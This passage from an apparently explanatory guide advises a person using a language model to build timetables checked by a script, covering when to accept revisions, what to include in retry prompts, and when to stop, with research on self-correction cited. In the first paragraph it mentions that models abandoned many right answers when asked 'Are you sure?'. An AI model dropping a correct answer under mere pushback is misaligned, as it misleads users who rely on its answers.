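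**When to accept a revision.** She accepts the first timetable that passes every test and doesn't ask "Are you sure?", because models abandoned many right answers when asked that. If none passes, she keeps the version that breaks the fewest rules. There is little evidence for this fallback. Jeon and colleagues tested acceptance by a classifier's score, not by a count of broken rules, and a timetable that breaks one rule may be harder to repair than one that breaks three.

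The script can't test fairness, so she can ask for one revision of a valid timetable, run the script again, and choose between the two versions herself. Self-correction made little difference or did harm on tasks where answers are hard to verify, such as recommending films, but no experiment has tested it on the fairness of a timetable.

**What to show the model again.** If the timetable fails, the next prompt contains that timetable, the rules it breaks and, at the end, the full list of rules. Repeating the question at the end recovered some of the accuracy that models lost after a follow-up, and in Javaji and colleagues' experiment, code got worse after the prompt no longer included the original task. The next prompt leaves out earlier drafts because clearing the history helped models debug programs.

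Naming the broken rules is reasonable to try, though it may not help. It helped greatly in RefineBench but made almost no difference in graph colouring, which is more like timetabling. In graph colouring, separate attempts worked as well as retries with feedback on the errors, so if the repair fails too, she asks for a new timetable without showing either draft.

**When to stop.** The number of retries depends on their cost and on how likely they are to succeed. Suppose finishing the timetable by hand takes 30 minutes and each retry takes 2 minutes of her time. A retry is worthwhile if

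chance of success × 30 > 2

which means a chance above about 7%. If the chances are 20% for the repair, 10% for the new attempt and 5% for another, she should stop after two retries. These percentages are invented, but the decline fits the debugging experiments. She could estimate better figures by recording how often retries succeed on her own timetables.

After that, she can finish the timetable by hand or give the rules to a solver such as Z3. If the rules are correct, the solver may find a valid timetable or prove that none exists, in which case more retries would not have helped.
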